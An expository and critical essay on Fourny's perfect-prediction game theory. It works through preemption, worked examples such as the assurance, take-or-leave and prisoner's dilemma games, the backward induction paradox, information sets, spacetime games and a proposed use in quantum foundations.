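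Suppose he had kept it. From layer 3 and every higher layer, the nearest world in which Row defects would then be mutual defection in layer 1, so she would always compare 2 with 1. Column could no longer count as rational when he cooperates with a defector, because defecting would have brought him 1. With the worst-case rule otherwise unchanged, the same outcomes would survive the procedure, since each has already passed the same comparisons in an earlier round.

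A drawback of the change is that imagining a different choice would no longer remove exactly one step of reasoning. The change also wouldn't help with strategies that lose all their outcomes in round one, such as E in the three-by-three game, because no possible world contains them in any layer.

### The impossibility triangle

Fourny regards the loss of logical insight as a consequence of his other assumptions. He conjectures that no "useful" model can combine full factual knowledge, full logical insight and necessary rationality, and he calls this an impossibility triangle. His own models have full factual knowledge and necessary rationality, but only a weakened form of logical insight, which he calls eventual logical omniscience.

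Under the weakening, rationality is necessary in these models but not necessarily necessary. For players in layer 2, rationality is necessary because everyone is rational in every logically possible world. But some of those worlds are in layer 1, where nothing is necessary, so rationality is not necessary there. The players can thus be sure that everyone would still have been rational if Row had defected, but not that rationality would still have been necessary. The same is true of knowledge of strategies.

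This qualifies Dupuy's picture of players who are rational and foresee one another whatever happens. Fourny mentions another definition of necessity that would cover only the worlds players can reach through a series of possible deviations. He expects his results to hold under it too, but prefers the simpler definition because it is closer to Dupuy's projected time.

The conjecture is not yet precise, because Fourny does not define "useful". It needs that word or a similar one to exclude models with only one world, which have all three properties trivially because their players know everything there is to know and have no alternatives.

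On one natural reading, a short argument supports the conjecture for finite games without ties. Suppose the players have full logical insight in every possible world, so there are no layers. Suppose also that if Row uses a strategy in some possible world, she could have used it in any other, and that doing so would have led to a possible world.

Now suppose that she uses at least two different strategies across the possible worlds. If she had used another of these strategies in the possible world where her payoff is lowest, she would have been in a possible world with a different outcome. Her payoff there would have been higher, since it cannot be lower than the lowest and there are no ties. She is therefore irrational in the first world, which contradicts necessary rationality.

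So Row uses the same strategy in every possible world. The same argument applies to every other player, so only one outcome is possible. This resembles the result Fourny wants but is much weaker, because the argument does not show *which* outcome is possible. With only one possible outcome, nobody has an alternative, so everyone counts as rational whatever that outcome is. It could even be the one in which Row cooperates and Column defects. If "useful" means that some player has a real alternative somewhere, no useful model of this kind exists. Fourny therefore needs the layers, because without them his assumptions would leave one outcome in each model but give no reason to prefer any outcome to another.

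Fourny still called the triangle a conjecture when he revised his paper on simultaneous games in 2019, and no proof or refutation seems to have appeared since. In *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime*, Fourny (2019) said that the same semantics also applies, "with a few adaptations", to games in which players see only some of the earlier moves.

Bjerring addresses a similar difficulty in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*. He notes that worlds that need not obey any logical rules make it easy to model people who cannot manage the simplest deduction, but that it is much harder to model people who reason well but not perfectly. He proves that, under certain standard conditions, attempts to do so end up describing either perfect logicians or people with hardly any logical ability. His result concerns ordinary limited reasoners and does not cover rationality in games, so it does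 not settle Fourny's conjecture.

A later approach by Bjerring and Mattias Skipper, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts steps of reasoning, as Fourny does. A person in their model comes to know a conclusion after some number of steps, ruling out more impossible worlds along the way. Fourny's players instead lose a step each time they imagine acting differently.

One may also doubt that the excluded worlds are *logically* impossible. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) separates impossible worlds that violate the laws of logic from those that obey them but are impossible for some other reason. A world in which both players defect violates no law of logic. It becomes contradictory only if we add that the players are rational there despite knowing that cooperating would have given them a higher payoff. Fourny adds this by declaring the players rational in every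 impossible world.

We could describe Row's defection with ordinary logic if we were willing to say that she would have been irrational to defect, but we would have to give up necessary rationality. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, accept a weaker assumption than necessary rationality: each player believes only that the others would still have been rational if she had switched.

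## Games played in turns: exactly one outcome survives

Chicken has no surviving outcome when the two drivers choose simultaneously, but it has exactly one if one driver chooses first and the other sees the choice. Fourny and colleagues proved that exactly one outcome survives in every finite game without ties in which the players move in turns and see all earlier moves.

### Trees and backward reasoning

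A game played in turns can be drawn as a tree. Play starts at the root, and at each node one player picks a branch, which leads either to another node or to an outcome with a payoff for each player. The game has perfect information if players always know which node they are at. The trees considered here also contain no dice rolls or other chance moves.

A strategy in a tree specifies a choice for every node where the player might have to move, including nodes that play never reaches. Different strategies can lead to the same outcome, so "profile" and "outcome" are no longer interchangeable.

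Nash equilibrium is too permissive in trees because it allows empty threats. Suppose Row moves first in chicken, and Column plans to go straight whatever she does. Row then does best to swerve, which gives her 1 and him 3, and neither gains by changing plans alone. But if Row did go straight, Column would rather swerve and get 1 than crash and get 0. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten excluded such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, the part of the game starting at a given node. Strategies that meet this condition form a subgame perfect equilibrium.

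We find a subgame perfect equilibrium by reasoning backward. At each of the last decision nodes, the player to move picks the outcome they like best. We replace the node with that outcome and work back this way to the root. Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, credit the method to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. If no player ranks two outcomes equally, each step has only one best choice, so there is exactly one such equilibrium.

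The game in which Peter decides whether to trust Mary, known as the assurance game, is a short example.

| | Peter's payoff | Mary's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Peter does not trust Mary** | 0 | 0 |
| **Peter trusts Mary, and she betrays him** | −1 | 2 |
| **Peter trusts Mary, and she keeps faith** | 1 | 1 |

If Peter trusted Mary, she would betray him, because she would get 2 by betraying him and only 1 by cooperating. Peter would then get −1, so he does not trust her, and both get 0 when they could both have had 1.

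### Preemption and choice

Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy start from the root instead and ask which outcome everyone could know in advance. They use two rules, one for removing outcomes and one for moving along the tree.

The preemption rule applies at a node $n$ that play reaches. Let $p$ be the player who moves there, $I$ the set of outcomes not yet ruled out, and $D(b)$ the outcomes that lie beyond branch $b$. Player $p$ preempts an outcome $o$ in $I$ beyond $n$ if some branch $b$ at $n$ still has outcomes and all of them are better for $p$ than $o$:

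$$u_p(o)\;<\;\min_{o'\in I\cap D(b)}u_p(o').$$

Under the choice rule, $p$ takes a branch if every remaining outcome beyond it is better for $p$ than every remaining outcome beyond the other branches. This choice eliminates the outcomes beyond the other branches. If only one branch still has outcomes, $p$ takes that one.

The players use preemption at the root until the choice rule applies, then do the same at the next node, and so on until they reach an outcome. That outcome, or the path to it, is the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium (PPE).

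In the assurance game, Peter gets 0 if he doesn't trust Mary and −1 if he trusts her and she betrays him, so he preempts betrayal. Trusting her can now lead only to 1, so he trusts her. Mary has one outcome left, so she keeps faith, and each gets 1.

Fourny and colleagues compare preemption to the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveler kills his young grandfather and so is never born to make the trip. If Peter foresaw that Mary would betray him, he would not trust her, and she would have no chance to betray him, so foreseeing the betrayal would prevent it. If he foresaw that she would keep faith, he would trust her and give her the chance to do so, so this outcome can be foreseen without being prevented.

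Peter has already trusted Mary by the time she moves, but she doesn't take the 2 because she thinks he would have foreseen a betrayal. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem likewise thinks the predictor would have foreseen the choice of two. If the game began with Mary's move, the PPE would be betrayal, since she would pick her favorite outcome. The PPE of a tree is therefore not made up of the PPEs of its subgames.

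One might object that Peter uses the option of not trusting Mary to rule out betrayal and then rules out that option too. Fourny and colleagues reply that the argument needs only "if" sentences, and they write each game as a system of such sentences. Three are enough here:

- If Mary betrays Peter, he does not trust her, because he would have foreseen the betrayal.
- If Mary betrays Peter, he trusts her, because otherwise she has no move.
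- If Mary does not betray Peter, he trusts her and she keeps faith.

The first two together imply that she does not betray him, and the third gives the solution. None of this requires Peter to actually distrust her.

The reply is sound, but the system leaves out a fourth sentence: if Peter is certain to trust Mary, she betrays him. The choice rule would yield this sentence if the players ruled out distrust first, and adding it would leave the system with no solution. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy exclude it because reasoning from the root rules out distrust only after ruling out betrayal. Backward reasoning also relies on this sentence. So the result depends on the order in which the players draw conclusions, as it does when they choose simultaneously.

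### Leaving money on the table

In the take-or-leave game, a referee puts dollars on a table one at a time. Peter and Mary take turns choosing whether to take all the money, which ends the game, or leave it, after which the referee adds another dollar. In the original game, the other player gets nothing, which creates ties, so Fourny and colleagues let that player's payoff grow too. In the five-dollar version below, Peter gets the last pot if both players leave the earlier ones.

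| Money on the table | Who takes it | Peter's payoff | Mary's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peter | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Mary | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Peter | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Mary | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | Peter | 5 | 3 |

By backward reasoning, Mary would take the four dollars rather than end up with three. Peter would therefore take the three dollars, and Mary would take the two, so Peter takes the first dollar and Mary gets nothing.

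Reasoning from the root, Peter can have 1 immediately. He preempts the outcome in which Mary takes the two dollars, because it gives him 0. The later outcomes give him 3, 2 or 5, all more than 1, so he leaves the dollar. Mary has to leave the two dollars, since the outcome in which she takes them has been eliminated. Peter can now have 3, so he preempts the outcome in which Mary takes the four dollars and he gets 2. The only other remaining outcome gives him 5, so he leaves the money again, and so does Mary. Peter ends up with 5 and Mary with 3.

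On her last turn, Mary gives up $4 for $3 because if she had been going to take the $4, Peter would have taken $3 and she would have got only $1.

In games like this one, where each player can stop or continue, a player stops only if stopping is better for them than every outcome that could still follow. A later outcome that is worse for the player than stopping is not a risk, because the player would have preempted it by stopping.

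This reasoning can also leave a player worse off, even one who moves first. In a larger example from the same paper, Peter first chooses between two branches. One gives him at most 1. On the other, Mary goes left or right, then Peter moves again. If she goes left, he can choose (4, 1), with his payoff listed first, or an outcome that gives him 0. If she goes right, he can choose (2, 3), (3, 2) or an outcome that gives him 5 and Mary less than 1.

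By backward reasoning, Peter would take the 5 on the right, so Mary goes left and he gets 4. Under perfect prediction, Peter's first move removes every outcome that gives him 1 or less. Going left guarantees Mary 1, so she then preempts the outcome that gives Peter 5. The remaining outcomes on the right give her 2 or 3, so she goes right, and Peter picks (3, 2). He gets 3 instead of 4 because Mary no longer has to fear that he will take the 5.

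### Why there is always exactly one

As long as two or more branches at a node have outcomes left, the player who moves there can preempt their worst remaining outcome, because they prefer every remaining outcome on another branch. They can then preempt the next worst, and so on, until only one branch has any outcomes left.

This gives a shortcut, which Fourny and colleagues turn into a fast algorithm. Player $p$ takes the branch that contains $p$'s favorite remaining outcome. Let $M$ be the most $p$ could have got from any other branch. Within the chosen branch, only outcomes that give $p$ more than $M$ survive.

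At least one outcome always survives, because a player's favorite remaining outcome is never the worst of those it competes with, so that player's move never eliminates it. The surviving outcome is unique because each move leaves outcomes beyond only one branch and the tree is finite, so play eventually reaches a single outcome.

To prove Pareto-optimality, suppose that some other outcome $\tau$ is better for every player than the PPE. Some player's move must have ruled out $\tau$. All outcomes that a player rules out are worse for that player than all those that survive the move, including the PPE. So $\tau$ is worse than the PPE for that player, which contradicts the assumption.

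Dupuy conjectured all three properties in 2000. Existence can fail in matrices, as in chicken, because both players' tests apply at once. In a tree, only one player's preferences count at each node, and the order of moves determines whose test comes first.

### Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma in turns

Suppose Row moves first in chicken. She removes the crash, which gives her 0, because swerving guarantees her at least 1. Going straight then guarantees her 3, so she also removes both outcomes in which she swerves. The remaining outcome is that Row goes straight and gets 3, while Column swerves and gets 1. Backward reasoning gives the same answer, since Column would swerve if Row went straight and go straight if she swerved.

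The prisoner's dilemma is more surprising. Row again moves first, and Column sees what she does.

| Outcome | Payoffs | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates, Column defects** | 0, 3 | Out, because defecting guarantees Row 1 |
| **Both defect** | 1, 1 | Out, because cooperating now guarantees Row 2 |
| **Both cooperate** | 2, 2 | Out, because defecting now guarantees Row 3 |
| **Row defects, Column cooperates** | 3, 0 | Survives |

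Row defects, and Column cooperates after seeing her do it. He gets 0, although defecting would have guaranteed him 1 whatever she did. Both would defect and get 1 each under backward reasoning.

The calculation never uses Column's payoffs, so changing all four of them would not change the result. In general, if the first mover's two favorite outcomes lie on different branches, she gets her favorite, whatever the other players prefer.

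This result follows from applying the rules correctly. An appendix to *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* covers all the games with the same form as the assurance game, in which Peter can stop or let Mary choose between two outcomes. There are 18 such games if the payoffs are 0, 1 and 2 for each player. The PPE and the subgame perfect equilibrium agree in 15 of them and differ in the following three.

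| Peter stops | Mary's first option | Mary's second option | Backward reasoning | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |
| 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

The top row is the assurance game with renumbered payoffs, and both players gain. In the other two games, Peter gains but Mary gets 0, although she could have guaranteed herself 1. Fourny and colleagues explain that Mary does worse in these games because Peter's power to preempt outweighs her inclination to deviate.

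The bottom row can be read as a choice about how to divide two dollars. Peter can split them equally with Mary or let her decide who gets both. According to the theory, he lets her decide, and she gives both dollars to him.

### What the explanation costs

The explanation is the same as for kept promises. If Mary were going to keep the two dollars, Peter would have foreseen it and split them, so she would never have faced the decision. Since she does face it, she must be going to give him the money. Fourny quotes a maxim of Dupuy's that forbids actions that would have been impossible if others had anticipated them. It forbids Mary to betray Peter in the assurance game or to keep the two dollars in this one.

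But these cases differ in what Mary would have got if Peter had foreseen the forbidden action. In the assurance game, he would not have trusted her, and she would have got 0 instead of 1, so she has good reason to be predictable and keep faith. In the game with the two dollars, he would have split them, and she would have got 1 instead of 0. If her choice and his prediction really depend on each other, she has every reason to be the kind of person who would keep the money. Similarly, in the prisoner's dilemma, if Column were going to answer defection with defection, Row would have foreseen this and cooperated, and Column would have got at least 2.

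Under the theory, Mary cannot reason this way. She can keep the money only if Peter lets her decide, but he would not do so if he foresaw that she would keep it. The theory therefore treats keeping the money as impossible, and she never compares it with giving the money away. She is rational only in the sense that she has no alternative. Players in simultaneous games also eventually run out of alternatives, but there an outcome survives only if it first passes a test of every player's payoffs, whereas the outcome of the game with two dollars never has to pass a test of Mary's payoffs.

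Guaranteeing an answer in every game means giving up the guarantee that it is individually rational. The answer is still Pareto-optimal, because no other outcome gives Peter as much.

### Turning a tree into a matrix

We can turn a game tree into a matrix by listing each player's complete plans. When Row moves first in the prisoner's dilemma, she has two plans and Column has four, because each of his plans specifies a response to cooperation and a response to defection. We can then apply the usual rounds of removal to the matrix.

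| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Copy Row | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 (survives) | 0, 3 (round 1) | 2, 2 (survives) | 0, 3 (round 1) |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 (round 1) | 1, 1 (round 2) | 1, 1 (round 2) | 3, 0 (round 1) |

The matrix has ties because different plans can lead to the same outcome. Two profiles survive, and both lead to mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2. The outcome that survives in the tree gives Row 3 and Column 0. In the matrix, round one removes that outcome, along with any other that gives Column 0, because Column can guarantee himself 1.

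In chicken with Row moving first, the tree gives (3, 1), but the same conversion leaves no outcome. In the two-dollar game, the conversion leaves the equal split. In the assurance game, both players still get 1.

Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, had already noted that a PPE can fail to be individually rational once the tree becomes a matrix. He explains that the matrix leaves out which moves make other moves possible. For example, Column can respond to defection only if Row has defected. The omission does not matter for Nash equilibrium, where a player takes earlier moves as given, but it matters for preemption, which works by removing a player's chance to move.

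The explanation accounts for the difference but doesn't show which answer is right. Mary's position and the amount she can guarantee are the same however we write the game down. So a reader may still reject the PPE, even after accepting the argument for simultaneous games because it begins with outcomes that no rational player would knowingly accept.

### The backward induction paradox

Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy also recommend the PPE as a solution to a long-standing problem with backward reasoning. In the take-or-leave game, Peter is supposed to take the first dollar because Mary would otherwise take the two. If he leaves it, Mary must conclude that the players' rationality was not common knowledge, since he would have taken the dollar if it had been. Pacuit and Roy describe two explanations available to a player in her position. The first player may have made a mistake, or he may doubt that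 she is rational or that she believes he is.

If Mary thinks that Peter tends to leave money he should take, she may do better to leave the two dollars, hoping he will leave the three so that she can take the four. If Peter expects her to think this, he is right to leave the first dollar, because he can then take the three. The argument that he takes the first dollar thus depends on what Mary would do at a node she could reach only if the argument's assumptions were false.

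Dekel and Gul list several apparently contradictory conclusions that theorists have drawn about common knowledge of rationality in game trees. Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction outcome. He meant substantive rationality, which requires that players would act rationally at each of their nodes, even those they know play will not reach. Binmore objected that rational players would not necessarily continue with backward induction after someone had deviated from it. Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply backward induction.

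Both theorems are correct, and a game that Pacuit and Roy use to explain Stalnaker's result shows how they can both hold. Ann moves, then Bob, then Ann again, and the player whose turn it is can stop or go on. The two players always get the same payoff: 2 if Ann stops at once, 1 if Bob stops, 0 if Ann stops on her second turn, and 3 if nobody stops. Reasoning backward from the last move gives the outcome in which nobody stops.

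Suppose Bob is sure that Ann will stop at once and that she would go on if she had a second turn. If she surprised him by going on at her first turn, he might no longer be sure about her second. He could then rationally stop and take 1, for fear that she would stop at her second turn and leave him with 0. Ann knows this, so she stops at once and gets 2. Each player would act rationally at every node, given what they would believe on reaching it, and this is common knowledge, yet they miss the outcome that is best for both.

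Aumann judges Bob's plan by what Bob knows before the surprise. At that point Bob knows that Ann would go on, so stopping would be irrational. Joseph Halpern showed that Aumann's and Stalnaker's results differ only in this respect. If we add to Stalnaker's model the condition that a surprise would not change the players' beliefs about later moves, backward induction follows again. The dispute is therefore about how people change their beliefs after a surprise. In *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), Binmore later accepted that Aumann's claim can hold under a suitable interpretation of "knowledge".

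Backward induction has other defenses. According to Pacuit and Roy, most theorists now derive it from rationality and common *strong* belief in rationality, a belief that players keep until they see something that contradicts it.

### Does the PPE avoid the paradox?

Balkenborg and Winter (1997) showed in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction* that backward induction requires players to know about the rationality of those who move later but not of those who moved earlier. Fourny and colleagues think this asymmetry causes the paradox, because a player who takes the past as given can find herself reasoning at a node that she knows play should never have reached. Under perfect prediction, earlier players also foresee later choices, and the reasoning moves forward from the root through nodes that play does reach. They conclude that their theory needs no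 assumptions about other nodes.

A later result of Aumann's makes this conclusion less significant than it looks. In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) studied a game whose payoffs have the same order as in the take-or-leave game above. He assumed only common knowledge, at the start, that players will be rational at the nodes they actually reach, and made no assumption about rationality at unreached nodes. He showed that the first player still stops immediately.

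His proof starts from the last node that play could reach under this assumption. If this is not the first node, the player at the preceding node knows that the next player will stop, and would have got more by stopping first. That player is therefore irrational at a node that play reaches.

In this game, avoiding claims about unreached nodes does not lead to the PPE. By Aumann's definition, Mary is irrational when she leaves the four dollars, because she knows that taking them would give her 4 and leaving them gives her 3. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy avoid his conclusion only because they define rationality differently at the nodes that play reaches. They assume that if she had taken the four dollars, Peter would have stopped earlier. The backward argument is unnecessary under that assumption. If we reject the assumption, we get the backward induction outcome without any paradox.

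The claim that the PPE requires no assumptions about other nodes is also not quite true. In the assurance and take-or-leave games, a player always preempts an outcome with a move that ends the game, so there are no later moves to make assumptions about. But in the prisoner's dilemma, Row rules out mutual defection because cooperating would have given her 2. This assumes that Column would have cooperated in return, although he would have got 3 by defecting. Play never reaches the node where he would make this choice, because Row defects in the solution.

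The PPE also includes no plans for unreached nodes. If Peter should stop but instead lets Mary move, a subgame perfect equilibrium specifies what she does next, though she may doubt the reasoning behind it. With the PPE, she could apply the two rules again from her own node, but she would have to begin by assuming that everyone had foreseen Peter's move, which nobody did.

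## Games in which players see only some earlier moves

In Fourny's theory, both players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate if they choose simultaneously, but if Row moves first and Column sees her move, Row defects and Column cooperates. In many games, players see some earlier moves but not others. In some card games, for instance, players bid openly but discard face down. Fourny extended the PTE to such games in *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime*.

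### Information sets

Suppose Peter, a baker, hands Mary a closed bag containing either a loaf or nothing, and before opening it she must decide whether to pay. *Nashian game theory is incompatible with quantum physics* uses the example of the closed bag. The game tree has one node where Mary holds a loaf and another where she holds an empty bag. She cannot tell which node she is at, so she cannot plan to pay at one and refuse at the other. The two nodes form an information set, a group of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart and where she has the same options.

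This game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, yet both prefer an honest exchange to no exchange. We can draw any matrix as a tree in the same way. The players move one after another, but each player's nodes all belong to one information set, so nobody learns anything from the order. If the bag is transparent, every node is its own information set. Simultaneous games and games with all moves visible are the two extremes of one family.

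Fourny's players know the outcome, so Mary can deduce what is in the bag even if she cannot look. Whether the bag is closed still matters, because it affects which decisions she is sure to face. If it is closed, she faces the same decision, whether to pay, no matter what Peter does. If it is transparent, she faces either a decision about a loaf or a decision about an empty bag, depending on Peter's move.

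This matters because Fourny lets players remove outcomes only at decisions that are sure to arise. Mary therefore does better when the bag is closed, because she and Peter then trade honestly. If the bag is transparent, Peter gives her nothing and she still pays him, just as Column cooperates although Row defects when the prisoner's dilemma is played in turns.

### Decisions that are sure to arise

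Let $S_{k-1}$ be the set of outcomes left before round $k$, and $D(J)$ the set of outcomes whose paths pass through the information set $J$. Play is sure to reach $J$ if

$$S_{k-1}\subseteq D(J),$$

which means that none of the remaining outcomes can come about without a decision at $J$.

Now let $D(J,a)$ be the set of outcomes that can follow if the player at $J$ chooses $a$. If player $i$ moves there, the payoff $i$ can guarantee is

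$$m_J^{(k)}=\max_{a}\;\min_{z\,\in\, S_{k-1}\cap D(J,a)}u_i(z),$$

where $a$ runs over the choices that still have outcomes. Round $k$ removes every outcome that gives player $i$ less than this threshold, and does the same at every other information set that play is sure to reach. With fewer outcomes left, play may be sure to reach further information sets in the next round.

The justification is the same as in the earlier procedures: if the players foresaw such an outcome, player $i$ would prevent it.

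The procedure requires that no path pass through the same information set twice. A path could do so if a player forgot having moved there. Such a player cannot tell the two occasions apart, so they must make the same choice both times. Fourny deletes the branches where the two choices differ.

### A game with one visible move

In a longer version of the game with the closed bag, Peter first decides whether to go to the market, and Mary sees whether he comes. If he does, he hands her the bag and she decides whether to pay. They enjoy meeting, so both would rather meet and exchange nothing than not meet.

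| | Peter's payoff | Mary's payoff | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Peter stays at home** | 1 | 1 | Out in round 2 |
| **Loaf in the bag, Mary pays** | 3 | 3 | Survives |
| **Loaf in the bag, Mary does not pay** | 0 | 4 | Out in round 1 |
| **Empty bag, Mary pays** | 4 | 0 | Out in round 3 |
| **Empty bag, Mary does not pay** | 2 | 2 | Out in round 3 |

1. Only Peter's decision about going is sure to arise. Staying at home guarantees him 1, so he removes the outcome in which Mary takes the loaf without paying.
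2. Going to the market now guarantees him 2, so he removes staying at home.
3. Every remaining outcome involves a meeting, so Peter is sure to fill or not fill the bag, and Mary is sure to decide about paying. A loaf guarantees Peter 3, which removes the outcome in which nothing changes hands. Refusing to pay guarantees Mary 2, which removes the outcome in which she pays for an empty bag.

Only the honest exchange is left. On the usual view, both would cheat at the market and get 2 each.

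Now suppose the trip is tiresome, so both would rather stay at home than meet for nothing. Staying at home then gives each 2, and a meeting at which nothing changes hands gives each 1. The other payoffs stay the same. On the usual view, Peter now stays at home.

Under Fourny's procedure, Peter can guarantee himself 2 in round one, which removes both outcomes in which Mary does not pay. Going to the market then guarantees him 3, which removes staying at home. Once Mary is certain to face her decision, paying is her only remaining option. Peter can guarantee himself 4 by bringing an empty bag, so he does, and Mary pays for it. She gets 0, although she could have guaranteed herself 1 by never paying.

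The small change in payoffs turns an honest exchange into a swindle because it lets Peter remove Mary's refusal before she can use it. If her threshold had applied from the start, she would have removed the outcome in which she pays and gets nothing, and the honest exchange would have survived in this version too.

Fourny makes her wait because an argument made earlier could rely on a move she might never get to make, such as betraying Peter in the assurance game.

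His further claim that once a decision is sure to arise, no later removal can invalidate an argument made there is too strong. In chicken, both drivers' decisions are sure to arise from the start, yet each driver rejects an outcome by relying on another that the opponent removes in the same round. The restriction guarantees that a player gets to move, but the outcome the player was relying on may still be removed.

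Fourny's example has 13 outcomes. In the first four rounds, only Peter's opening decision has any effect. The payoff he can guarantee rises from 2 to 3 and then to 9, until he has removed every outcome on one side of the tree. One of Mary's decisions and a later one of Peter's are then certain to be reached, and two more rounds leave a single outcome, which gives him 12 and her 13. The procedure works even though Mary, at her last decision, does not remember her previous choice.

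Like the PPE, the solution specifies choices only at the information sets that play actually reaches.

### What carries over

Fourny proves that at most one outcome survives if there are no ties. Suppose that at least two outcomes remain. Play is sure to reach the information set that contains the last node shared by all their paths from the root. Let $z$ be the remaining outcome that the player who moves there likes least. Because the paths separate at this node, at least one choice that does not lead to $z$ still has outcomes. The player prefers all of these outcomes to $z$, so that choice guarantees more than $z$ gives, and the round removes $z$. The set therefore shrinks until it has one outcome or none.

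The surviving outcome is also Pareto-optimal because, as in matrices, a round that removes an outcome also removes every outcome that is worse for everyone.

The PTE for matrices and the PPE for trees are special cases. In a matrix, every path passes through each player's single information set, so all the players' thresholds apply from the first round. In a tree with all moves visible, the remaining outcomes can separate at only one node that play is sure to reach. Only the player at that node has anything to decide, so the players remove outcomes one at a time, in the order of their moves.

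An outcome always survives in trees, but not in every game of this larger family. Chicken, for example, has no surviving outcome. Fourny gives no general condition for when an outcome survives, but his rule implies a partial answer. A single threshold never removes all the remaining outcomes, so the last ones can disappear only in a round where the thresholds of at least two information sets conflict.

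An earlier visible move can prevent such a conflict. Suppose Row can publicly decline to play chicken, which she likes better than swerving while Column goes straight, but less than both swerving. Having this option lets her remove the crash and the outcome in which she alone swerves. She then removes declining, because playing now guarantees her something better. Column swerves in both remaining outcomes, so Row goes straight and gets her favorite outcome because she had the option to decline, even though she doesn't use it.

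### Signals and the speed of light

In Minkowski spacetime, the flat spacetime of special relativity, no signal travels faster than light. Light takes several minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so if Row on Earth and Column on Mars decide within a minute of each other, neither can learn the other's choice in time. Observers moving at different speeds may disagree about who chose first. In game theory, the two decisions count as simultaneous. If Column instead decides a day later, a signal from Row can reach him beforehand, and all observers agree that she chose first, so the decisions are successive.

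Fourny (2020), in *Games in Minkowski Spacetime*, calls a set of decisions located in this way a spacetime game. The distances need not be astronomical, since even tiny delays matter in high-frequency trading. A decision may have preconditions, as when Mary can pay only if Peter has come to the market. Players know every earlier choice from which a signal could have reached them. To turn such a game into a tree, we list the decisions in any order that puts the sender of a possible signal before its receiver. All nodes that represent the same decision then form one information set.

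Some games do not fit this reading. Suppose B sees A's choice, and C sees B's choice but not A's. If a signal can travel from A to B and from B to C, it can also travel from A to C, so under this reading C should know A's choice too. In ordinary life, C might not know it because nobody told C. The generalized PTE still applies, because it requires only a tree with information sets, regardless of why a player cannot see a move.

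In *Spacetime games subsume causal contextuality scenarios*, Fourny (2024) later allowed players to lack information that a signal could have brought them. Samson Abramsky and colleagues had drawn on his idea of treating experiments as games in their framework for quantum experiments, and Fourny showed that this framework is equivalent to a subclass of spacetime games. The equivalence concerns only who can choose what and when, not payoffs, so it does not support the PTE as a way of solving the games.

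### The proposal for quantum physics

Fourny hopes to use these games to predict individual results in quantum experiments, for which quantum theory gives only probabilities. In the standard experiment, two distant physicists each choose a measurement on one of a pair of particles. Del Santo and Gisin (2026) explain in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* that John Bell derived a limit on how strongly the results can be correlated if they have only local causes and the physicists' choices are independent of those causes. The correlations found in experiments exceed this limit. Most physicists still assume the choices are independent, but Fourny (2019) drops that assumption in *Contingent free choice*. He treats the experiment as a game in which the physicists choose what to measure and nature chooses the results, perhaps by minimizing some physical quantity. The PTE then picks out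 a single outcome, including the physicists' choices. They could have chosen otherwise, but then things their choices cannot cause might have been different too.

A theorem by Colbeck and Renner (2010) seems to rule out better predictions than quantum theory's. In *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power*, they assume that quantum theory gets the statistics right and also describes the measuring process, and that a free choice is independent of everything it could not have caused. They conclude that no further accessible information can improve the predictions.

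For a pair of maximally entangled particles, the proof uses a chain of $2N$ measurements, alternately on one particle and the other. Neighboring measurements nearly always agree, but the two ends of the chain nearly always disagree. If extra information made one result likelier at the start of the chain, it would have to favor the same result at every step, including the end, where the opposite result is required. The average bias can therefore be at most

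$$2N\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi}{4N}\right),$$

which approaches 0 as the chain gets longer. The argument needs independence at each step, because the bias in one physicist's result must not change with the other's choice of measurement.

Fourny accepts the theorem and rejects its assumption about choice. Others have criticized that assumption without going as far. *About possible extensions of quantum theory* (Ghirardi and Romano, 2013) calls it unnecessarily strict and describes a theory that goes beyond quantum theory by using information nobody can access. *On the Colbeck–Renner Theorem* (Landsman, 2015) made the proof rigorous, but needed further assumptions that Landsman thought might seem unnatural for a theory with hidden variables.

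The usual objection to giving up independence is that experiments would no longer give us reliable evidence. If our choice of what to measure can depend on hidden properties of the thing measured, we can blame any unwelcome result on a biased choice of measurement. The physicist Alain Aspect has written that he would leave physics if a conspiracy in the past could explain everything. Pauschitz, Moseley and Fourny (2026), in *Extending quantum theory with AI-assisted deterministic game theory*, quote this as an example of an emotional argument, but the worry about evidence is not merely emotional.

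Fourny replies that his theory lies between full independence and the complete absence of free choice. The dependence comes from a general rule about rational choice, so it needs no coincidence in the initial state of the universe. This would be a good answer if the payoffs were known, but without them the rule excludes very little. The theory also needs payoffs for whatever selects the measurements, which may be a random number generator. And since experiments always have results, the payoffs must never produce a game like chicken, in which no outcome survives.

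Two results that Del Santo and Gisin review make the task harder. Physicists can derive limits like Bell's even if the choices are only very slightly independent, so a small dependence would not be enough. Quantum theory also predicts that networks of three particle sources can produce correlations that no local theory with independent sources can explain, even though nobody chooses a measurement. Fourny would therefore have to give up the independence of separate sources as well as that of the physicists' choices.

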